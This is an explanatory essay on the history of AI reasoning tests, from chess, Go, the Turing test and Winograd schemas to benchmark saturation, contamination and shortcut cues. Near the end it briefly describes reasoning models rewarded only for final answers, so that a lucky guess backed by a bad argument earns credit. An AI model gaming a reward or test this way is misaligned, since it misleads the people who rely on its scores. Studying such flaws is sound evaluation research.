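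ChessBase's *Forget chess* quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who thought that Go might do for the study of intuition what chess had done for logic. ChessBase replied that a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably come first, as it had in chess. Go still had its standing in 2004, seven years after the Deep Blue match, when the computer scientist Peter Drake called it one of AI's "grand problems," according to IT Brew's *Where Does AlphaGo Go Now* (2025).

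*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, dealt with both difficulties. One neural network, the policy network, learned which moves were worth considering. Another, the value network, learned to estimate who was winning. Both learned from human games and self-play. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the networks to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions. Even without search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

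In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this happened a decade before many experts had thought it possible. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but one of its moves changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, in a remark quoted on Google DeepMind's website.

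The sceptics of the 1990s were right that Go needed something like an expert's eye for patterns, but they assumed that programmers would have to understand this skill and write it down, as Fotland had tried to do. AlphaGo learned it through training, so its makers could build a champion without first explaining human intuition. ChessBase was also partly right, because AlphaGo relied on a great deal of computation, though most of it wasn't blind search.

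Many AI researchers took up DeepMind's methods, but Go did not become an accepted measure of general intelligence. The journalist who had reported Hut's forecast in 1997 returned to the subject with an article called *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a post-mortem on a later test, explains that board games were poor measures of intelligence because most people don't excel at checkers, chess or Go and are no less intelligent for it.

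### Turing's game

Turing's test avoids that objection because anyone can hold a conversation, and a conversation can be about anything. Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then asked what would happen if a computer took the man's part. In the version that most researchers now consider standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine for five minutes, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

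Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered the game as a replacement, as the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*. Turing didn't say that a pass would prove that a machine thinks, but he did compare a version with only one witness to an oral examination, which tests whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

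Early attempts to run the Turing test gave it a bad name. The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, rewarded the chatbots that judges found most humanlike. In 2014 the organizers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by fooling a third of the judges. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance. The organizers took their pass mark from Turing's forecast that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes. Turing had offered this as a prediction about progress, not as a standard for thought. Kocijan and colleagues describe the Loebner contest as of "dubious worth" and Goostman as "clearly non-intelligent".

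The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much more careful trial, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, and published their hypotheses in advance. In each round, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was human. The software delayed the AI's messages to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. For comparison, they included ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s.

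Two of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told them to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, doesn't know much about the world, and usually answers in fewer than five words, without a full stop. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human, where guessing would give 50%.

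| System | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, judges identified it as the human more often than they did the real people it was compared with. It had clearly passed the Turing test, which would have astonished almost everyone 75 years earlier.

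However, it is weak evidence of reasoning. The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate from 28% to 69% among the students. The model was the same with and without the persona, so the difference came from its manner rather than from better reasoning. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the next window. But a well-chosen style may be enough to do that if the interrogator is judging mainly by style.

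The interrogators did judge largely by style. They made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, though Turing had expected such questions to be part of the game. They most often cited the way a witness wrote to explain their verdicts. Some judged a witness human because it didn't know something, and those verdicts were more likely to be right. Some chose ELIZA because they thought no AI would be so rude. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program, which would make no sense if the game measured intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures "humanlikeness".

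Philosophers had also discounted passing the Turing test long before a machine did it, as Block did with his lookup table. Rapaport adds that there is no single Turing test. Using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he separates friendly conversation with an ordinary person, which language models pass every day, from aggressive probing by an expert, who can still find differences between the models and people. Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport thinks everyday usage has changed in this way but educated opinion has not.

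### An organized search for replacements

Researchers had begun looking for a better test before any system passed a controlled trial. In 2015 Marcus held a workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test", and in 2016 *AI Magazine* published a special issue with the same title. Contributors proposed a range of tests, including school science exams and physical construction tasks, because they thought no single test would be enough. At the workshop, the computer scientist Dan Weld warned that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress. This soon happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of the leading candidates at the time.

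### Pronoun puzzles

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, had proposed this challenge in 2010 as a test that would be trivial to mark and hard to cheat on. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the original example. The best-known puzzle begins with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A reader who is asked what "it" refers to answers "the trophy" without noticing that the word could have meant the suitcase. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. The two versions form a Winograd schema.

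The pairing defeats many simple strategies. A program that always picks the first object mentioned will answer "the trophy" both times, which is right for "large" and wrong for "small". One that always picks the object nearest the pronoun will make the opposite mistake. Any program that relies only on words the two sentences share will also give the same answer to both, and so get one wrong. Because the tester randomly chooses one sentence from each pair, such programs will score 50% on average, while people score around 95%.

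Levesque also tried to rule out clues in the word that changes. A schema in which women stop taking pills because they are either pregnant or carcinogenic is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. One about a racing car that passes a school bus because it is going so fast would also be too easy, since a program could find by searching the web that "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Nothing so obvious links "large" to trophies or "small" to suitcases. To answer, it seemed, a program had to know that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container too small.

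Davis, who had written about Hofstadter's failed chess forecast in 1996, wrote most of the puzzles. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed him and predicted that the challenge would lead to "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. Hofstadter liked Winograd's sentence but considered it only one type of example among thousands.

The test remained difficult for AI for some years. Six systems entered the only official contest, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems. These problems lacked the schemas' twin sentence with a changed word, but the organizers meant them to be about as hard. Most of the other systems contained hand-written knowledge about the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 a system scored 57.1% on the schemas, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes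 as the first result better than chance. Even that was modest evidence, because with so few puzzles, the best of ten programs that guessed would have had a more than one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

Then scores rose quickly. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% with a language model trained on a large body of text. Another team had reached 90.1% by November, after further training a similar model on about 44,000 pronoun puzzles, most of them written by paid crowd workers.

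Kocijan then joined Davis, Marcus and others to write a retrospective on the test. They concluded that it had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had not adequately tested common sense. Some of the puzzles were faulty. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People often speak of repairing roofs and rarely of repairing trees, so a program could find the answer from word associations. Another team found 37 such cases among the standard 273 sentences. These flaws alone can't explain the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

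Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed models' success to lax scoring, knowledge leaked from the training data and leftover clues. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly. But Kocijan and colleagues note that the study covered only models trained on the task, not later ones that succeeded without such training. Their wider claim that AI systems lacked reliable common sense rested on the errors of models from around 2022, so it doesn't establish what current systems can do. Their case against the test doesn't depend on that claim. A model might use the fact that large objects don't fit into small containers to work out a pronoun but fail to use it when planning how to pack a box, and the schemas couldn't reveal that failure.

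### What the tests had failed to rule out

All these tests drew much of their appeal from the assumption that if people do something by thinking in a certain way, a machine must do it that way too. Kocijan and colleagues name this as one of their own mistakes. McDermott had given a reason to doubt the assumption in 1997, which was that people have little idea how they do such things themselves. Test designers can rule out only the methods they think of, and in each case a machine succeeded by a method that nobody had ruled out.

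The oversights differed from test to test. Everyone in chess knew about search, but many underestimated how strong it would become on faster hardware. Go experts were right to dismiss search on its own, but overlooked the possibility that a program could learn to judge positions from examples. Levesque's rules for the schemas excluded the word counts that a web search could provide in 2010, but not a model that had absorbed far subtler patterns from a vast amount of text. Whether some of those patterns amount to knowledge about trophies and suitcases is still debatable. The Turing test placed no restriction on method and relied on the interrogators to ask probing questions, which most of them didn't do.

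After Deep Blue and AlphaGo won, critics could call them narrow because each could only play its game. GPT-4.5 could write programs and answer exam questions as well as make small talk, so the debate was instead about what the interrogators had been judging.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest tests that are somewhat harder to mark, in which systems read long documents, answer in their own words, or carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions. They also suggest questioning a system interactively to probe how deeply it understands. This is close to the oral examination that Turing described in 1950, and it would need more skilled examiners than most people are in a five-minute text chat.

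## How a benchmark gains standing and stops telling systems apart

Most of the best-known reasoning tests of the past decade have been large sets of short questions that a program can mark. They have followed much the same course. Researchers publish a test that AI systems do badly on, developers start to report their scores on it, and teams compete for first place until the top scores bunch together near the maximum. Developers then turn to a harder test.

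Benchmarks used to take a long time to gain standing and then stop telling systems apart. Researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 1993, and for years people used it to test new methods. Programs now read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the test as essentially "solved". Recent reasoning tests have often gone through the same stages within one to three years.

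### Why shared tests came to govern machine learning

Shared tests became the norm because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had little money and wanted to know what it was paying for. For about three decades, it had given a few leading AI laboratories large grants with hardly any checks. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), some of its managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged a project partly by how nervous its presenter looked. Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

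In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in which every team would work on the same task. DARPA would count how many words each team's program transcribed correctly from recordings the program had not processed before. The winner would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. Researchers now call this the common task method.

The first contest, in 1987, was between a Carnegie Mellon University system built on hand-written rules and a statistical system from the company BBN, of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part.

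Quanta Magazine presents the 1987 result as a cause of the later funding drought. Koch and Peterson say the drought came first and the contest was a response to it. Their account seems more likely, at least for speech and language research, where funding had been scarce since about 1970.

Counting correct words was a crude measure, because it gave trivial and crucial words equal weight. But it settled a dispute that years of argument had not, and other areas of AI soon copied the method. Eventually the leading conferences rarely accepted a paper on a new method unless it beat the best existing score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls this the "iron rule", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Koch and Peterson point out that the rule ignored how many examples a program needed to learn from. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against that number, but tables of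 accuracy alone largely replaced those plots, so a method that learned from fewer examples got less credit for it.

Hardt, whose book on benchmarks came out in 2026, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks the practice should have failed. He made the argument earlier in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test questions away, because anyone who tries many variants of a program on the same questions will end up with one that happens to suit those questions. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and spent years trying variants on them.

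He argues that they succeeded because rankings carry over from one test to another, even though scores don't. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks, usually did well on ImageNet, which is far larger. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the well-known ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

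If Hardt is right, benchmarks have reliably shown which of two systems is better. Claims that a machine has reached human level, or that it can reason, usually rest on the score itself, which did not carry over to new test data.

Language models have made even the rankings less reliable. Each model is trained on a different and mostly undisclosed part of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training all the models on the same practice material before testing them. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of the top models depend on which other models are included.

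Suppose a benchmark ranks models on three tasks and adds up their places, so that the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 to B's 5. Then two weaker models enter. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third, which drops A to fourth place there. A's total is now 6 and B's is still 5, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

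Hardt also worries that researchers will run out of people able to mark the answers. Models can mark one another's work, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a small number of human-marked answers. But when the models under test are at least as good as the model marking them, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

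### How a test gains standing

A new test attracts attention only if machines have plenty of room to improve. El Filali and Bedar (2026) report in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, thinks a new test has no chance of succeeding if the best model already scores 80%. They suggest aiming for a first score between 0.1% and 10%.

A test needs more than low scores to gain standing, because researchers publish far more tests than anyone uses. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined more than 26,000 machine learning papers to see which datasets they relied on. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if the papers in a research area use all the available datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020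 the median across areas was 0.60, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After adjusting for each area's size and age, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all uses.

Some concentration is healthy, because researchers need a shared test to compare their methods, and they learn a test's faults by using it a lot. Good datasets are also expensive to make. But Koch and colleagues suspect that famous datasets attract still more use because a good result on one brings more recognition than a good result on a dataset that suits the problem better. Only about 7% of the papers on generating images evaluated their programs on datasets made for that purpose. The trend towards concentration was weaker in language research, where people created new datasets more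 often.

Since then, company announcements have largely replaced academic papers as the place where a test gains standing. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released models in 2025, a total of 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students.

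This finding and that of Koch and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies counted different things, but both found a few very popular tests. Developers now choose the tests, and each can supplement the few that everyone expects with others on which its latest model does well. Developers also write more of the tests than before. Of the people who created the 2025 benchmarks that Western companies highlighted, 64.5% worked in industry.

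A broad title also helps a benchmark gain standing. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, complain that researchers had come to treat a few datasets as measures of general ability in language or vision. They compare this to a children's story about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and has rooms for tall things and for carrots. Baack and colleagues found the same habit in 2025. The most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning mostly covered science and technology, especially mathematics, and different companies said the same test measured different abilities.

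Citations and appearances in launch posts therefore show that people in the field care about a test. They don't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends on how easily a system without the ability could pass.

### From GLUE to FrontierMath

Six tests served in turn as the standard challenge for language models. Starting scores were about the same on the first two, and each later test had a lower starting score than the one before.

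| Test | Published | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 90.3 (January 2021) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (March 2023) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 91.9% on its Diamond subset (November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
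| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% on a revised version (September 2026) |

Alex Wang and colleagues assembled GLUE from nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Within fifteen months, a program had beaten the score of ordinary people, which was 87.1. Wang's group had already prepared SuperGLUE, a successor with eight harder tasks, including one made up of Winograd schemas. People scored 89.8 on it, and Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat that score in January 2021.

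MMLU, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shifted the focus of testing from sentence understanding to knowledge. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored the 43.9% shown in the table, where guessing would give 25%. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Few tests have had higher standing. Hardt's essay describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

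David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that searching the web would hardly help. Specialists answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly, while skilled people from other fields managed 34%, even with half an hour per question and full use of the internet. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who runs the group's benchmarking, praised the test for remaining useful after the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which saturated several mathematics tests at once. He estimated that GPQA became saturated about two years after its creation. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called it "clearly saturated".

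Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions written by nearly a thousand experts. In the paper that introduced it, by Long Phan and colleagues, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions.

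For FrontierMath, Epoch AI commissioned new problems from mathematicians and kept most of them unpublished. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The first three tiers run from advanced undergraduate mathematics to the early stages of research, and models solved under 2% of the problems when the test appeared in November 2024. Tier 4, added in July 2025, consists of research-level problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

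Tests with lower starting scores have not reliably lasted longer. Tier 4 started at 5% and lasted fourteen months, while scores on GLUE started at 70 and reached the human level in fifteen months. The comparison is rough, because passing ordinary people is a different endpoint from reaching the maximum score.

The tests also differ in what a good score shows. MMLU tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning, and a model could answer many of its questions from memory. A good score on Tier 4 is better evidence of reasoning, since its problems were new and their answers are hard to guess. However, a program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn credit for an argument that mathematicians would reject.

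### Why new tests start so low

According to the University of Sydney (2026), every question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam was tried on leading AI models and rejected if a model answered it correctly. This selection guaranteed that those models would score low on the finished exam at first, however they would have done on all the submitted questions.

Such a filter can make two equally knowledgeable models score very differently. In an invented example, each model knows 500 of 1,000 facts, and what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. The organizers test the first model and keep only the 500 questions it gets wrong. On this exam, the first model scores 0% and the second about 50%. In the same way, a newer model can beat an older one on a filtered test partly because it has different gaps in its knowledge.

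Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 2 of every 100 submissions have a wrong official answer, and that models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter removes about 78 of the 98 sound questions but keeps both faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 9%, and a perfect system could no longer score much above 91%.

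The filter can't account for most of the later rise on Humanity's Last Exam. A question survived only if every model the makers tried failed it, so a new model would benefit much less from having different gaps than in the invented case. To reach 74.2%, Fable 5.2 must have had knowledge or skills that none of the earlier models showed, or have found the answers with its tools. It is hard to tell from the total how much of the gain came from each.

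### Measuring saturation

Researchers used to call a test saturated when it looked full. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. Their index S compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the random error one would expect in that gap:

S = exp(−R²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

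s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, n is the number of questions, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. When the scores are far apart compared with SE, R is large and S is close to 0, and when they are practically tied, S is close to 1.

If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 91%, then SE = √(0.0475/20 + 0.0819/20), or about 0.080, where 20 is the square root of 400. The gap of 0.04 is about half of that, so R is about 0.50 and S is about 0.78, which means the test hardly separates the models. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, SE falls to 0.036, R rises to 1.11, and S falls to 0.29, so the test still separates them fairly well.

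Akhtar and colleagues count an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of them exceeded 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the formula treats n, the number of questions. The textbook formula for the standard error divides by n, but the researchers divided by its square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. Dividing by n would give the 400-question test an S of 0.007, which they class as very low saturation, while ignoring n would give it an S of 0.99. Only 18% of the real benchmarks stayed in the same category when the formula divided by n, and only 23% did when it ignored n. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, so the study's ranking is more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

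The index also doesn't measure how close the leading models are to full marks. If the best model scored 12% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scored 10%, S would be 0.96. The researchers recognize this and call such a test stagnant, but the formula can't distinguish a test that every model has mastered from one they all do badly on. The leading models may therefore still have plenty of room to improve on some of the 29.

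A test's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size is partly built into the formula, which gives a longer test a lower S for the same scores. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age was a more consistent predictor in a model that considered all the properties together. The study couldn't show whether tests become saturated because developers keep optimizing for them or simply because models improve with time.

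Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a test. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Secrecy can still prevent contamination, but when models really get better at a task, their scores on a private test will also approach the maximum, as they did on FrontierMath's largely unpublished Tier 4.

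Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to how long a test stayed useful either. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but they were also newer. Tests written by experts held up better than tests of a similar age written by crowd workers. The researchers cited ARC-AGI as one example of a resistant test, though the leading models have since saturated its original puzzles.

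Saturation can be good news, since models that reach the ceiling of a valid test have mastered what it measures. But 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, so models may tie at the top of any of those 40 for other reasons.

### What happens to a solved test

Developers tend to stop mentioning a test once their models do well on it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci, 2026) describes a study by Deveci and Duygu Ataman of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. They counted a benchmark as solved if a model from any of the three companies reached 80%, and 27 met that standard. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, and the two older ones involved video.

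After a company's models had reached a high score on a benchmark, its later releases used the benchmark less or dropped it. A company has little to gain from announcing that it has moved from 96% to 97%. But readers of launch posts then mostly see unsolved tests, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. They may also not notice if a new model has become worse at something an older one could do. Deveci also reports that models' scores often fall sharply on a new, harder benchmark. Familiarity with the older benchmark may have raised the earlier scores, though scores would fall on a harder test anyway.

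Replacing solved tests is getting more expensive. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host spoke of millions of dollars for a new benchmark, and the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Adamczewski had expected it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release, including one that he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

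Burnham didn't regard this as a waste. People still learn something new from a test that turns out to be saturated when it is released, but it can't show which of next year's models is better.

### Joining old tests to new ones

Because solved tests disappear from the announcements, an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare them anyway. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that

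score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high if a small increase in capability raises a model's score a lot.

In the original study, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 1, a harder one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 5. The formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 95% on the easy test and GPT-5 almost 100%, which makes them look similar. On the harder test, it predicts 12% for GPT-4 and 96% for GPT-5. An older model might score 50% on the easy test but close to zero on the harder one. Because GPT-4 has scores on both tests, it can be used to compare the older model with GPT-5. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues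 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles modeled on the Winograd schemas.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have shown such a long trend, because each covers only a small part of the scale.

The method is less reliable for new tests, where nearly all models score close to zero. With a slope of 5, GPT-5 would score about 0.1% on a test of difficulty 4 and practically nothing on one of difficulty 5. Those scores are too close to tell the tests apart, so Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. They had placed the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, well beyond the models of late 2025, but Tier 4 was saturated nine months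 later.

The index also reduces everything a model can do to one number. That works better than one might expect, but Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that involved pictures. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that the two models were roughly tied on the index. But when the staff gave them tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

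## How systems score well without the ability a test is named for

Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans couldn't do arithmetic by having people ask it the same kinds of problems without knowing the answers themselves. Researchers use a similar method when they suspect an AI system of using a shortcut. They change the test so that the shortcut no longer works but the ability still would, then check whether the score drops. They have traced high scores to surface cues, memorized questions, and training aimed at the form of the answer. They have also found tests that were marked incorrectly.

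### Cues in the wording

In 2015 Samuel Bowman and colleagues published a large set of sentence pairs for testing whether a program can tell what follows from a sentence. To make the pairs, they showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A program had to read the caption and one of these sentences, called the hypothesis, and decide which of the three kinds it was.

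Three years later, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak hid the captions. Without them, a program should have scored about 33% by guessing, but Gururangan's simple text classifier scored 67%. When the crowd workers needed a false sentence, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, so words like "nobody" and "sleeping" revealed the answer. On MultiNLI, a later collection that became part of GLUE, a program could score 53% from the hypothesis alone.

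This experiment, called a hypothesis-only baseline, shows that a cue exists, but not that stronger programs rely on it. Gururangan's team therefore retested three leading programs on just the questions that the classifier had got wrong without the caption. The programs' scores fell by about 15 points. Questions without a giveaway word could also be harder in other ways, which may explain some of the drop.

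Tom McCoy and colleagues built a more direct check in 2019 and named it HANS, after the horse Clever Hans. It includes pairs of sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share nearly all their words, although the second doesn't follow from the first. Programs that did well on MultiNLI usually answered that it did, because sentences that shared many words in their training data had usually had "yes" as the answer. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, the programs made far fewer of these mistakes.

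### Memorized questions

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI made a new version of the test in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI had released online in 2021. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. A model that can do school mathematics should score about the same on both sets, so a lower score on GSM1k would suggest that the model had memorized the old questions.

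Several models, especially from the Phi and Mistral families, did worse, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the study. The models that assigned the highest probability to the exact wording of GSM8K questions tended to have the largest gaps, which suggests that memorization was a cause. But the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed hardly any gap, so contamination explained very little of their scores.

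Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found an easier way to make new questions. For GSM-Symbolic, released in October 2024, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps of the solution. Almost all of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, by up to about nine points. The team took this as a sign that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

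The evidence for that conclusion was thin. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. With 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small drop can easily be due to chance. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh's team had said. Once they allowed for the harder arithmetic, half of the 8 changes were no longer significant. In 5 of the 8 models, the drop also stopped being significant whenever the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for a short program. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, but these results don't support a general conclusion about language models.

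In Mirzadeh's most striking experiment, which the 2026 study did not repeat, the Apple team added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows one of the problems, slightly shortened, without and with the clause.

| Plain question | Question with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|
| Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? |
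| Answer: 190 | Answer: still 190 |

Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the altered problems, the worst-affected model lost 65 points, and o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, lost about 17. A likely explanation for these drops, which are too large to be luck, is that school problems seldom include a number the solver doesn't need, so using every number is a good rule for passing school tests. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that such experiments show that models fail, but not which part of their computation goes wrong.

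### Training for the form of the answer

A model can also do well because its developers trained it to produce the kind of answer the test rewards. From late 2024, companies trained "reasoning models" by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing whatever led to a correct final answer. Mathematics competitions with only numerical answers suit this method, but a lucky guess backed by a bad argument earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

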